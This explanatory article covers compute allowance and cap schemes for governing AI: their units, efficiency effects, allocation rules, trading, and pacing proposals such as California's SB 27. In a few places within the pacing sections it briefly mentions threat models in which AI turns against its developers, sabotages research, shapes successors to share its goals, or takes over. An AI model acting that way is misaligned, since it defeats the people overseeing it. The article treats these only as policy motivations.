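# Compute allowance schemes for AI: how efficiency-based allocation affects firms under a cap

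## What a compute allowance scheme is

A compute allowance scheme limits how much computation AI developers may use in a given period and divides that limit among them as allowances. Each allowance gives its holder the right to use one unit of computation, or of the electricity used for computation, depending on what the scheme limits. Most proposals let developers buy and sell allowances. These schemes are modeled on pollution control, particularly the carbon market that the European Union opened in 2005.

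"Compute" means computing power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why regulators might prefer to target compute rather than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical objects, a few companies dominate their production, large numbers of them use a noticeable amount of power, and inspectors can measure how much computing they do. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The report lists slowing AI progress and "compute caps" among the options open to policymakers, though its authors disagree about which options they would want. The caps it describes are physical limits on networking chips.

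### Training, inference and the units

Developers use compute in two stages, training and inference. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is running the trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question or an AI agent takes a step in a task. Training involves a few enormous runs, but inference happens so often that it can use a similar amount of compute in total. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate that the largest training runs use close to 10²⁷ operations and that an average query to a model with half a trillion weights uses about 8 × 10¹⁴. At 2.5 billion queries a day, their figure for OpenAI, inference would use roughly 7 × 10²⁶ operations a year.

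The boundary between the stages is less clear than this suggests, because developers also run models for their own purposes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore separates external inference, which serves customers, from internal inference, which includes coding agents, evaluations and the trial runs that a new model learns from. The rules of a scheme that covers "inference" have to specify which kind they cover.

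The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. A chip running at a steady 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need eight seconds for the average query above.

Hardware efficiency is the computation that a chip performs per unit of energy. People in the industry often call it "FLOP per watt", which taken literally makes little sense, since a watt is already a rate: one joule of energy per second. What they mean is FLOP/s per watt, and there the seconds cancel:

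(FLOP/s) ÷ (joules/s) = FLOP per joule

So a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s while drawing 1,000 watts has an efficiency of 10¹² FLOP per joule. The inverse is the chip's energy intensity, E, which here is 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi define E as "watts-per-FLOP", but they need joules per FLOP.

### A cap with two firms

In a made-up example, two firms, Alder and Birch, each use 60 units of computation a year, where a unit is 10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator caps their combined use at 100 units and gives each firm 50 allowances. Alder loses only $2 million for each unit it gives up, because it runs a lot of low-value work, while Birch loses $6 million. If the regulator lets them trade, Birch might buy ten allowances from Alder at $4 million each.

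| | Alder | Birch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use before the cap | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Allowances received | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Use without trading | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Cost without trading | $20m | $60m | $80m |
| Use with trading | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Cost with trading, after payments | $0 | $40m | $40m |

Total computation is 100 units either way. Trading moves the cuts to the firm that can make them cheaply, and the combined cost halves.

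Suppose the regulator instead gives Alder 40 allowances and Birch 60. Neither firm has any reason to trade, and each uses what it used in the last case. But Alder is $40 million worse off than it was with trading, and Birch is $40 million better off. When firms receive a fixed number of free allowances, the split between them affects who bears the cost but not who computes. If the number depends on what a firm does, such as how much it computes this year or how efficient its chips are, the allocation also affects who computes, because firms have a reason to change their behaviour to receive more.

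Trading is also possible without a cap. In what Bornstein and Bedi call a credit programme, the regulator sets a baseline, and firms that stay below it earn credits that firms above it must buy. If the baseline is an intensity, such as a number of joules per FLOP, the scheme is usually called a tradable performance standard. It limits the average intensity across firms but lets the total grow, since every new entrant that beats the baseline earns credits of its own.

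### Two purposes that can conflict

One purpose of a cap is to save energy. Bornstein and Bedi cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030, to nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. They want AI companies to do more with less electricity.

The other purpose is to slow or control the development of powerful AI. People who want this fear that developers will build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control them. Their main fear is that AI will soon do AI research by itself and speed up its own improvement. They call the remedy pacing, which *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines as intervening to delay when AIs of a given capability appear.

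A single rule can serve one of these purposes and defeat the other. Suppose a regulator caps electricity, and a developer's share is one megawatt running all year, or about 3.2 × 10¹³ joules. On chips that perform 10¹² FLOP per joule, this allows 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer moves to chips twice as efficient, it allows 6.3 × 10²⁵. Electricity use has not risen, but the computation available for building powerful AI has doubled, and a scheme that rewards firms for efficient hardware makes the next doubling come sooner. More efficient chips do not loosen a cap on FLOP, but better algorithms do, because they let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations.

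Which activity a scheme caps matters as much as which unit it uses. Dean and Larsen would cap the share of its compute that a company spends on making AI more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The idle share stays at 7%, so the chips run as much as before and there is no reason to expect a lower electricity bill. The cap could still do a lot to slow AI development. In a summary, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", the runaway in which AI improves AI, by a year. Bornstein and Bedi would do nearly the reverse, capping inference for customers but not training. Under their scheme, a company short of allowances could use its spare chips to train its next model.

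### The proposals for tradable allowances

Bornstein and Bedi published their proposal in January 2026, and it became a position paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), titled *Position: We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*. They want to lower energy use and emissions, and to give a better chance to academics and small companies, who cannot afford the hardware of the industry's leaders. Each year, a governing body would give free "AI Allowances" to every company whose computing exceeds a set amount. The allotment would be based on a company's own computing, multiplied by a benchmark for energy intensity. Companies could sell allowances they did not need or save them for later years, and would face harsh penalties for exceeding them. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies would earn money by selling to large,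 wasteful ones. They make the allowances free because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay. They leave out training because they think a cap on all AI computing would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They support the scheme with a simple equilibrium model rather than a trial.

Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, also draws on the economics of pollution. It proposes regulating the part of computing that Bornstein and Bedi exempt. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them in each period, and require developers to hold tradable permits. The permits would be risk-weighted, so a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer of them for the same run. Some of the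 money raised by auctions would fund auditing and evaluation in countries that have little of either. Christoph gives no figure for the cap and acknowledges that "compute is not harm", that developers may split their work into pieces too small to count, and that governments may misuse the monitoring. The article is only a few pages long and leaves much of the design unfinished.

Tradable permits also appear in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy recommendation from 2026 in which governments hold off superintelligence until 2040. The permits in its "Plan A" cover the production of new chips and robots. The state would auction them and distribute the revenue to citizens, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), which likens the arrangement to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. The limit is loose by ordinary standards, since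 chip and robot production could still grow fourfold each year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part to negotiate. The reviewer argues that a per-capita limit would erode China's lead in robots, and that the United States would object to a limit based on what each country already has. Firms under a national cap would have a similar dispute over whether to base allowances on existing holdings.

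### Thresholds, caps and the law so far

Several laws and bills already specify an amount of compute in FLOP, usually as a threshold rather than a cap. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes how the United States and the European Union set thresholds for training compute above which a developer must report, test its model's capabilities and monitor incidents. The American rule was part of a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. A common threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers it an advantage that training runs below the threshold avoid the regulatory burden.

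A threshold triggers duties but doesn't limit the total compute a developer uses. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer may do ten training runs of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP each if it completes the paperwork and testing for all ten. A hundred runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP trigger no duties, though they use more compute in total. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on large runs, the developer would have to stop after the fifth of the larger runs or buy someone else's allowances.

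If a threshold is too low, too many firms have to comply with it, whereas if a cap is too low, firms have to do without computation they would have used. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, raised the first problem about a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He said it was about 100 times below the level of the leading models and could burden smaller developers, according to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026).

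No government appears to run a compute allowance scheme for AI as of December 2026. Singapore rations the power capacity of new data centres, which constrains AI along with other computing. The closest thing to a cap on AI computing itself is a Californian bill, SB 27. Its sponsor, Josh Becker, introduced it on 7 December 2026 and announced it in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that lawmakers will consider it in a session that starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. Congress might override the bill. A federal discussion draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody has formally introduced that draft.

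SB 27 contains both a threshold and a cap, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, describe in *Analyzing SB 27*. The threshold covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion in the past year on frontier research and development. From April 2027, the cap would limit the percentage of their compute that these developers may use for such research, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. A companion bill, AB 1, uses 10²⁵ FLOP only as a threshold, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB*, a reading of both texts.

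Even if SB 27 passes, it will not create an allowance scheme. It limits the share of each developer's computing that can go to research but sets no total for the industry, so a developer that doubles its chips can also double its research computing. Lifland and colleagues point out that a company could also carry on its research with smaller models, because the bill's limits cover only models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

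## Choosing what the cap counts and whom it covers

A cap can limit the number of operations, the hours that chips run, the energy they use or the power capacity of their data centers. The choice hardly matters while hardware stays the same, because anyone can convert one figure into another, but it starts to matter when firms buy better chips. A different kind of cap limits the share of a firm's compute that goes to a particular purpose.

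### What happens when a firm doubles its efficiency

In a made-up example, a developer called Cedar runs 10,000 chips all year, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and drawing 1,000 watts. Together they draw 10 megawatts and perform 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. They use 87,600 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $7 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. A regulator then caps Cedar at this level. Cedar considers switching to chips that perform twice as many operations per second and draw the same power.

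| What the cap counts | Cedar's limit | FLOP allowed, old chips | FLOP allowed, new chips | Electricity bill, new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | $3.5m |
| Chip-hours | 87.6 million | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | $7m |
| Energy | 87,600 MWh | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | $7m |
| Power capacity | 10 MW | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | $7m |

The energy row follows from a formula that Bornstein and Bedi give, F = A/E, where F is the number of operations a firm may perform, A is its allowances and E is its energy intensity. Halving E doubles F. Under the FLOP cap, more efficient chips would only save Cedar $3.5 million a year on electricity, which would hardly justify buying them. It would need 5,000 chips. At $30,000 each, the price Bornstein and Bedi give for Nvidia's H100, they would cost $150 million, or more than 40 years of savings. So a regulator should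 cap energy if it wants efficient hardware, but not if it wants to limit computation.

Energy and power capacity give the same result in the table only because Cedar's chips always run at full power. If they ran at 60% of full power on average, a capacity cap of 10 megawatts would limit Cedar to about 52,600 megawatt-hours a year, while an energy cap of 87,600 megawatt-hours would let it install nearly 17 megawatts of chips. Customer demand varies through the day, so a capacity cap restricts inference most at the busiest hours. A long training run draws power steadily, so it loses little under such a cap. Bornstein and Bedi's allowances come in "power units" of, for example, one megawatt, to be used over a year. This could describe either kind of cap, so the rules would have to specify which.

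Chip-hours are easier to count than operations, since the regulator needs to know only how many chips a firm ran and for how long. But a raw count treats slow and fast chips alike, so firms would buy the fastest ones. Larsen and Dean would therefore convert the hours into "H100-equivalents", so that an hour on a chip twice as fast as an H100 would count as two. If the conversion ratios were accurate, Cedar would gain no more computation from its new chips than it does under a FLOP cap. It could still gain by keeping its chips busier, because an hour in which a chip spends half its time waiting for data counts as much as an hour of full use.

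Rules that count FLOP have to define which operations count and whether a less precise operation counts as much as a more precise one, because chips perform less precise operations faster. California's SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them, and Lifland and colleagues warn that developers could choose a method and assign chips so that their research looks as small as possible. Suppose a developer owns 100 old chips and 100 new ones, and the new ones have twice the rated speed but do only slightly more useful work. If it runs its research on the old chips, it can report that research takes a third of its compute, whereas the same research on the new chips would take two-thirds.

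### Better algorithms

Better algorithms weaken a FLOP cap, though better hardware does not. If developers learn to build the same model with a third of the operations, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP allows models that would previously have needed 3 × 10²⁷. The regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds to keep capabilities where they were. The table shows how long algorithmic progress would take to undo a cap, at three assumed rates of progress.

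| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time to undo a cut to half | Time to undo a cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 4 months | 1 year |

Lifland and colleagues suggest that the current rate is high. They wrote in December 2026 that a newly trained model under 10²⁵ FLOP can probably already beat larger models from several months earlier, although this was a judgement rather than a measurement. If Sacks is right that the leading models use about 100 times that much compute, efficiency could have improved by tens of times within a year. Better algorithms may not explain all of this gain, because a small model can also learn from the outputs of a large one.

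A cap might change the rate, and there are arguments in both directions. Bornstein and Bedi think scarcity makes developers inventive. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had limited access to the best chips because of American export controls. It developed models that activate only part of their network for each piece of text and compress what they hold in memory. These models came close to the leading ones at a fraction of the cost. Bornstein and Bedi see this as a success, but it also suggests that developers may make up much of what a cap takes away, which would concern anyone who wants the cap to slow AI down.

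However, developers need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses this assumption in a simple model of AI's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the model, the time horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Because compute and the time horizon have both been growing at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that had been doubling every six months would take a year to double.

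Taken literally, the model implies that a cap that stopped all growth in compute would eventually stop progress too. But it rules out the case that most worries supporters of pacing, in which AI systems do the research and improve their own software faster and faster on the same chips. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. DeepSeek is not a counterexample to the model, because the company still had chips for experiments. Under the model, a cap that exempts experiments does nothing to slow the search for better algorithms, so it matters which computing the cap covers.

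### Reasons for capping inference only

Bornstein and Bedi would cap only the inference that serves customers, exempting experiments and training. They fear that a cap on all AI computing would harm research. They also cite research that inference accounts for an outsized part of AI's emissions. Finally, they point out that companies like OpenAI earn most of their money from inference, and expect that newcomers could earn money from their allowances and compete better.

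Their own figures only weakly support the first of these reasons. They put OpenAI's inference at around 10²⁷ FLOP a year, about as much as they say one of the largest training runs will soon use. They estimate that its 2.5 billion daily queries use about 850,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, or 0.3 terawatt-hours a year, while they expect all data centres to use nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Those figures are for chatbot queries, and an AI agent that works for hours on one request uses far more, so inference may well matter more now. But in Larsen and Dean's illustration, serving customers takes 19% of a company's compute and research on capabilities takes 64%. If the company used electricity in the same proportions, a rule that cut customer inference by a tenth would save about 2% of its electricity, or nothing if the company put the spare chips to other work.

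The argument about newcomers would apply just as well to a cap on training, because any scheme that hands out free allowances gives firms something to sell. Academics, whom Bornstein and Bedi particularly want to help, would probably get no allowances. Only companies that use more than a set number of FLOP would receive them, and few university groups would reach that number. According to the paper, academics lack the hardware to train and run large models, which an inference cap would not give them.

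The remaining reason is the fear of harming research. That is a good reason if the cap is meant to save energy, but a reason to do the opposite if the cap is meant to slow the development of powerful AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that companies use a minimum of perhaps 70% of their compute for customer inference and perhaps 25% for safety research, which would leave only 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Few would want to publish their best ideas for making AI more capable, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. Raising the inference minimum to 100% would turn the rule into a pause, since companies could use their compute only to serve customers.

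A company that started from the 19% in Larsen and Dean's illustration would have to serve nearly four times as much inference to reach 70%, and might have to cut its prices sharply to find the demand. If the rule ignored idle chips, the company could instead comply by switching off almost three-quarters of its computing, without serving any more customers. Both responses would slow research, but only the first would benefit customers.

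### Training runs or all research

A cap on training runs is the most obvious way to slow AI, and in some respects the easiest to apply, because the runs are few, large and planned in advance. But training accounts for less of AI progress than it used to. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, lists some of the reasons. Developers now use inference both to improve models' answers, by having them reason for longer, and to generate training data. They also update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a revised one. Under a cap on training runs alone, all of this could continue, as could the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

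Such a cap could also delay progress that then arrives rapidly, a problem known as "overhang". AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training compute leads to rapid progress later only if both the restriction ends suddenly (or developers evade it) and AI can then largely catch up to where it would have been. For example, if a cap held training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for three years while developers doubled their chips every year, they could train with eight times as much compute on the day the cap ended. Whether they caught up would depend partly on how much they had learned in the meantime, and they would learn less under a cap that also covered experiments.

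For these reasons, several proposals cover research as a whole. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a developer's total research compute and a progressive tax on research compute below the cap. The cap is for dangers that could arise suddenly, such as an AI that turns against its developers, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually as AI improves. A separate limit on the size of any single training run would be a backstop in case developers evaded the cap and the tax.

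### The AI Futures Project's cap on research share

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 proposal, by Larsen and Dean, caps the percentage of a company's compute that can go to what they call capabilities research: training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, and any internal use of AI in support of these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities also counts. They admit they have no precise definition, but they do not think this matters much as long as companies can't use the exempt categories to make large gains in capability.

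A 15% cap would require a company that spends 64% of its compute on such research to cut that share by more than three-quarters. Larsen and Dean expect this to bring a year's delay, which they say is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and they say governments should use the year to set up something more durable. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any of the details.

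A cap on the share of compute that a company spends on research allows more research as the company grows. If the company doubled its total compute every year, its research would be back to its old level in about two years, or sooner with better algorithms. Buying chips for research would cost much more than before, however, because for every chip it added to research, the company would have to run almost six others on something else. The cap would therefore favour companies with hundreds of millions of customers, which can use those other chips, over companies that mainly do research and have no use for them, even if both were equally careful. If idle chips count towards the total, a company could also raise its research limit by buying cheap old hardware that it never meant to use.

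Larsen and Dean's proposal and SB 27 both leave room for a second measure, the deployment lag, which makes a company wait before it uses a new model in its own research. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a lag of about nine months. Lifland and colleagues think the two measures work well together. A cap slows research strongly and immediately, while a lag is better at slowing a "takeoff", the period of very fast progress that may follow once AI does all the research.

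Suppose AI did all the research and each model needed two months to build a better one. Without a lag, there could be six new generations in a year. With a nine-month lag, each generation would take eleven months, so there would be about one. A 15% cap might slow progress much less at that stage. If the AI researchers learned four or five times as much from each experiment as people had, they would make up for most or all of the lost compute. Today, while people still do much of the work, the lag would slow progress less than the cap. The lag would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals, which a cap on quantity does only indirectly.

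### The cap in SB 27

California's bill contains both measures, and both would start on 1 April 2027. Lifland and colleagues explain that the bill's threshold for covering a developer, $1 billion in yearly research spending, includes pay as well as compute. The capped share covers training, experiments and running AI agents. For a period after a model's weights last changed, the developer could train it, test it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The bill leaves blank both the length of this period and the percentage for the cap.

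Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the California Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027, the office could also restrict the pace of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. Before doing either, it would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Fines could reach the greater of $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of the company's worldwide revenue, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too.

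Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain a year or so if things go very well. Their two main concerns are that it exempts models under 10²⁵ FLOP and that it will slow AI too little and too late. One of them puts even odds on AI systems outperforming the best human researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap would start, and the others expect this later in 2027. On those timelines, the cap may have almost no time to work. If such systems arrive several years later than they expect, the cap will have loosened a lot by the time it matters most, because it grows with each company's chips. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have done so a year ago, because he would have worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He also reports that Roon, an OpenAI employee who likes the companion bill AB 1, has mixed feelings about SB 27 because it relies on fractional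 compute caps.

### Coverage thresholds and firms near the line

Most schemes exempt small firms because measuring and reporting would be costly for them and they account for little of the total. The threshold can be based on a firm's annual compute use, as in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, the size of its largest training run, or its spending. AB 1 uses only training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and SB 27 adds a spending test.

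Sacks attacked the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in October 2026, when a federal bill he attributed to Anthropic was circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The California bills adopted the same threshold in December. Lifland and colleagues then criticised SB 27 for exempting too much, and want its exemption for research with models below 10²⁵ FLOP removed or revised.

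Both complaints can be right, because the threshold determines both which firms are covered and which models are exempt. Sacks is concerned about the firms it covers. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the cost falls as chips improve, so a fixed threshold covers more small firms over time. Lifland and colleagues are concerned about the models it exempts, which become more capable as algorithms improve.

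SB 27's spending test deals with most of Sacks's objection. A start-up that spends $14 million on a training run is far below the $1 billion threshold, and Focal News reports that Becker, the bill's sponsor, expects the law to apply to five companies. Mowshowitz still expects opponents to call the bills a gift to the largest companies, but argues that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. But Lifland and colleagues worry that a company could stay under $1 billion by doing more of its work on smaller models, because the test counts only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

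A sharp threshold gives firms near it a strong reason to stay below. Suppose SB 27 capped research at 15% of a developer's compute, and a developer that spent $990 million a year on research used 64% of its compute for that purpose. If it spent another $20 million, it would have to cut its research compute by more than three-quarters. To regain the lost research compute under the cap, it would need more than four times as many chips in total. Most firms in that position would stop at $990 million, at least for a while. A firm that crossed the threshold might spend so much less on research under the cap that it was no longer covered a year later and could expand its research again.

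Under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, some firms would want to be large enough for the cap to cover them. Covered firms receive free allowances, and a firm more efficient than the benchmark receives more than it needs and can sell the rest. A firm less efficient than the benchmark would have to buy allowances, so it would prefer to stay small enough to be exempt. The scheme could end up with many sellers and few buyers among the firms near the size threshold.

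A regulator can reduce the jump by applying the limit only to compute above the threshold, much as a higher rate of income tax applies only to income above a certain level. A firm slightly over the threshold would then face only a slight restriction. The progressive tax in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* could work this way.

Erben and colleagues address the other weakness, that a fixed number goes out of date. They advise the European Union to use its own threshold, also 10²⁵ FLOP, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and to review the number regularly, which the EU's AI Act already allows for. Updating the threshold this way would keep smaller firms out as chips become cheaper, but a developer planning a large training run would find it harder to predict whether the rules would apply, because that would depend on what its rivals were building. It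 also would not help with capable small models. If those are the main concern, the regulator has to limit what developers do with their compute whatever the size of the model, and use a test such as spending to decide which developers to cover.

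## Choosing a rule for handing out allowances

After setting a cap, a regulator has to decide who gets the allowances. It can auction them, give every firm the same number, or base each firm's share on its past use (grandfathering). It can also vary how many allowances a firm must hand in for the same computation, depending on how risky its work is. Most carbon markets that give allowances away use an efficiency benchmark instead.

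Three invented firms show how the rules differ. L is large and efficient. It does 100 units of computation a year and uses 0.8 units of energy per unit. M does the same amount of computation but uses 1.25 units of energy per unit. S has the same hardware as L but does only 10 units of computation. Together they use 213 units of energy a year, and the regulator caps the total at 191.7, a 10% cut. One allowance covers one unit of energy.

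### Grandfathering and equal shares

Bornstein and Bedi give the formula for grandfathering as A = γ × H, where H is a firm's use in an earlier period and γ is a fraction below one, which the regulator lowers over time. Here γ is 0.9. Under equal shares, each firm gets a third of 191.7.

| | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances needed to carry on as before | 80 | 125 | 8 |
| **Grandfathering:** allowances received | 72 | 112.5 | 7.2 |
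| Computation possible without trading | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Short or spare | 8 short | 12.5 short | 0.8 short |
| **Equal shares:** allowances received | 63.9 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Computation possible without trading | 79.9 | 51.1 | 79.9 |
| Short or spare | 16.1 short | 61.1 short | 55.9 spare |

Grandfathering spares existing firms a sudden shock, since each can still do 90% of its former computation, and the regulator needs only past records to apply it. But M receives 56% more allowances than L for the same amount of computation, because its hardware is worse. If M had bought better chips before the baseline period, it would have received only 72 allowances. Bornstein and Bedi cite research finding that grandfathering encourages less investment in efficient technology than benchmarks do. Once the regulator has permanently fixed the baseline, however, M has a strong reason to invest, because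 with L's chips it could do all its former computation with 80 allowances and sell the other 32.5. Firms have less reason to invest if they expect the regulator to update the baseline, because a firm that saves energy today would then get fewer allowances later.

Grandfathering also suits a slow-changing industry better than AI. If S's computation had grown from 10 units to 40 since the baseline period, it would still receive 7.2 allowances but would need 32.

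Equal shares favour small firms, and Bornstein and Bedi reject them for that reason. They think it unfair to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, the same number of allowances as Harvey AI, a start-up that sells AI tools to lawyers. They expect large companies would have to limit or reduce the number of users they serve. In the example, without trading, M would lose almost half its computation while S held eight times as many allowances as it needed. If S did not expand, the three firms' combined computation would fall from 210 units to 141, a far bigger cut than the regulator wanted.

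Equal shares also require the regulator to decide what counts as one firm. L could split itself into ten subsidiaries and claim ten shares unless the regulator treated the whole group as one firm.

### What trading and auctions change

Who trades with whom depends on what computation is worth. Suppose the value of each firm's computation, after running costs, is spread evenly from zero to $10.6 million a unit. The price of an allowance then settles at $1 million. L and S need 0.8 allowances for a unit of computation, so they give up any unit worth less than $800,000, or 7.5% of their computation. M needs 1.25 allowances, so it gives up any unit worth less than $1.25 million, or 11.7%. These cuts save the 21.3 units of energy that the cap requires.

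| | L | M | S | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used, whatever the rule | 74.0 | 110.3 | 7.4 | 191.7 |
| **Grandfathering:** trades | buys 2.0 | sells 2.2 | buys 0.2 | |
| Cost to the firm | $5.0m | $5.2m | $0.5m | $10.7m |
| **Equal shares:** trades | buys 10.1 | buys 46.4 | sells 56.5 | |
| Cost to the firm | $13.1m | $53.8m | gains $56.2m | $10.7m |
| **Auction:** purchases | 74.0 | 110.3 | 7.4 | 191.7 |
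| Cost to the firm | $77.0m | $117.7m | $7.7m | $202.4m |

The costs include payments for allowances and the value of the computation each firm gives up. Under equal shares, S makes more from selling allowances than the roughly $53 million that all its computation was worth before the cap. This assumes that S, as the only seller, doesn't hold out for a higher price.

In an auction, firms state how many allowances they would buy at each price, and the regulator sets the price at which they want 191.7 in total. That price is again $1 million, so the firms pay the regulator $191.7 million, although the cap destroys only $10.7 million of value. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2010) describes the same problem with pollution taxes, where firms pay once to reduce their emissions and again for the emissions that remain. Existing firms therefore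 have a strong reason to lobby against auctions.

Auctioning allowances raises money for the public and spares the regulator from deciding which firms deserve them. With a tight cap, the sums could be enormous. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes an AI Futures Project scenario with an American cap of 80 million robots in 2032, permits that cost around $200,000 per robot, and a dividend of $45,000 for each citizen. Selling 80 million permits at that price would raise $16 trillion, about enough to pay the dividend to 350 million people. If the state gave the permits away, their value would go to the companies' owners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that companies would also find it harder to avoid paying for permits than to evade an ordinary tax on capital, because they would have to pay before they could build anything. However, auctions would spread only the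 proceeds, so a few owners would still hold most of the chips and robots.

Making allowances free, as Bornstein and Bedi do to keep companies from moving abroad, does not necessarily keep them at home. If L moves one unit of computation abroad, it needs 0.8 fewer allowances and gains $800,000, either by buying fewer or by selling the spares. Hahn and Stavins say that ordinary free allocations compensate shareholders but do not affect a firm's competitiveness. To keep companies from leaving, the regulator would have to take back the allowances of any company that left, or give more to companies that computed more at home. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme does the latter, so any protection it offers against relocation comes from tying allowances to domestic computation.

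### The independence property

Each firm uses the same amount of energy under all three rules, just as Alder and Birch each did the same amount of computing under either split of their allowances once they could trade. Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property, and it holds if allocations are fixed and the market works well. A firm that uses an allowance it holds gives up the market price it could have sold it for, and a firm without one has to pay that price, so using an allowance costs both firms the same. The economist David Montgomery proved this result for pollution permits in 1972.

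Bornstein and Bedi's own model has this property, which undermines their argument that equal shares would lead large companies to serve fewer users. In the model, a company does x operations and its model's error is x⁻ᵏ, where k describes how quickly performance improves with more computation. Each operation costs a to run, and the right to perform one trades at price b. The company does best when it performs

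x* = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

operations. The number of operations that its allowances permit, F, does not appear in this formula. It affects only how many the company sells, F − x*, or buys if that number is negative. If OpenAI received no more than Harvey AI, it would have to buy a lot of allowances, but it would perform just as many operations as with a generous allocation. It would have good reason to complain about the expense, but its users would not notice the difference.

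The property lets legislators use allowances to win votes without weakening the cap. When the US Senate debated a market in sulphur dioxide permits in 1990, power companies in Ohio faced high costs because they burned high-sulphur coal. Hahn and Stavins recount that giving these companies bonus allowances secured the support of John Glenn, an Ohio senator. A legislature could win the support of large AI companies in the same way. It could also help academics, whom Bornstein and Bedi's scheme would mostly leave out, by giving universities a fixed number of allowances to sell.

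Hahn and Stavins examine six conditions that can break the property. One is the cost of trading, which includes finding partners, bargaining and paying lawyers. The property still holds if this cost is the same for every allowance, but it can fail if brokers charge less per allowance for large trades. In the 1980s, American refineries traded credits for the lead they added to petrol. A fifth of a sample of 87 refineries made no trades in 1983 and 1984, and buyers had to check whether the credits on offer were valid. Hahn and Stavins report an estimate that trading costs reduced the programme's cost-effectiveness by 10 to 20%.

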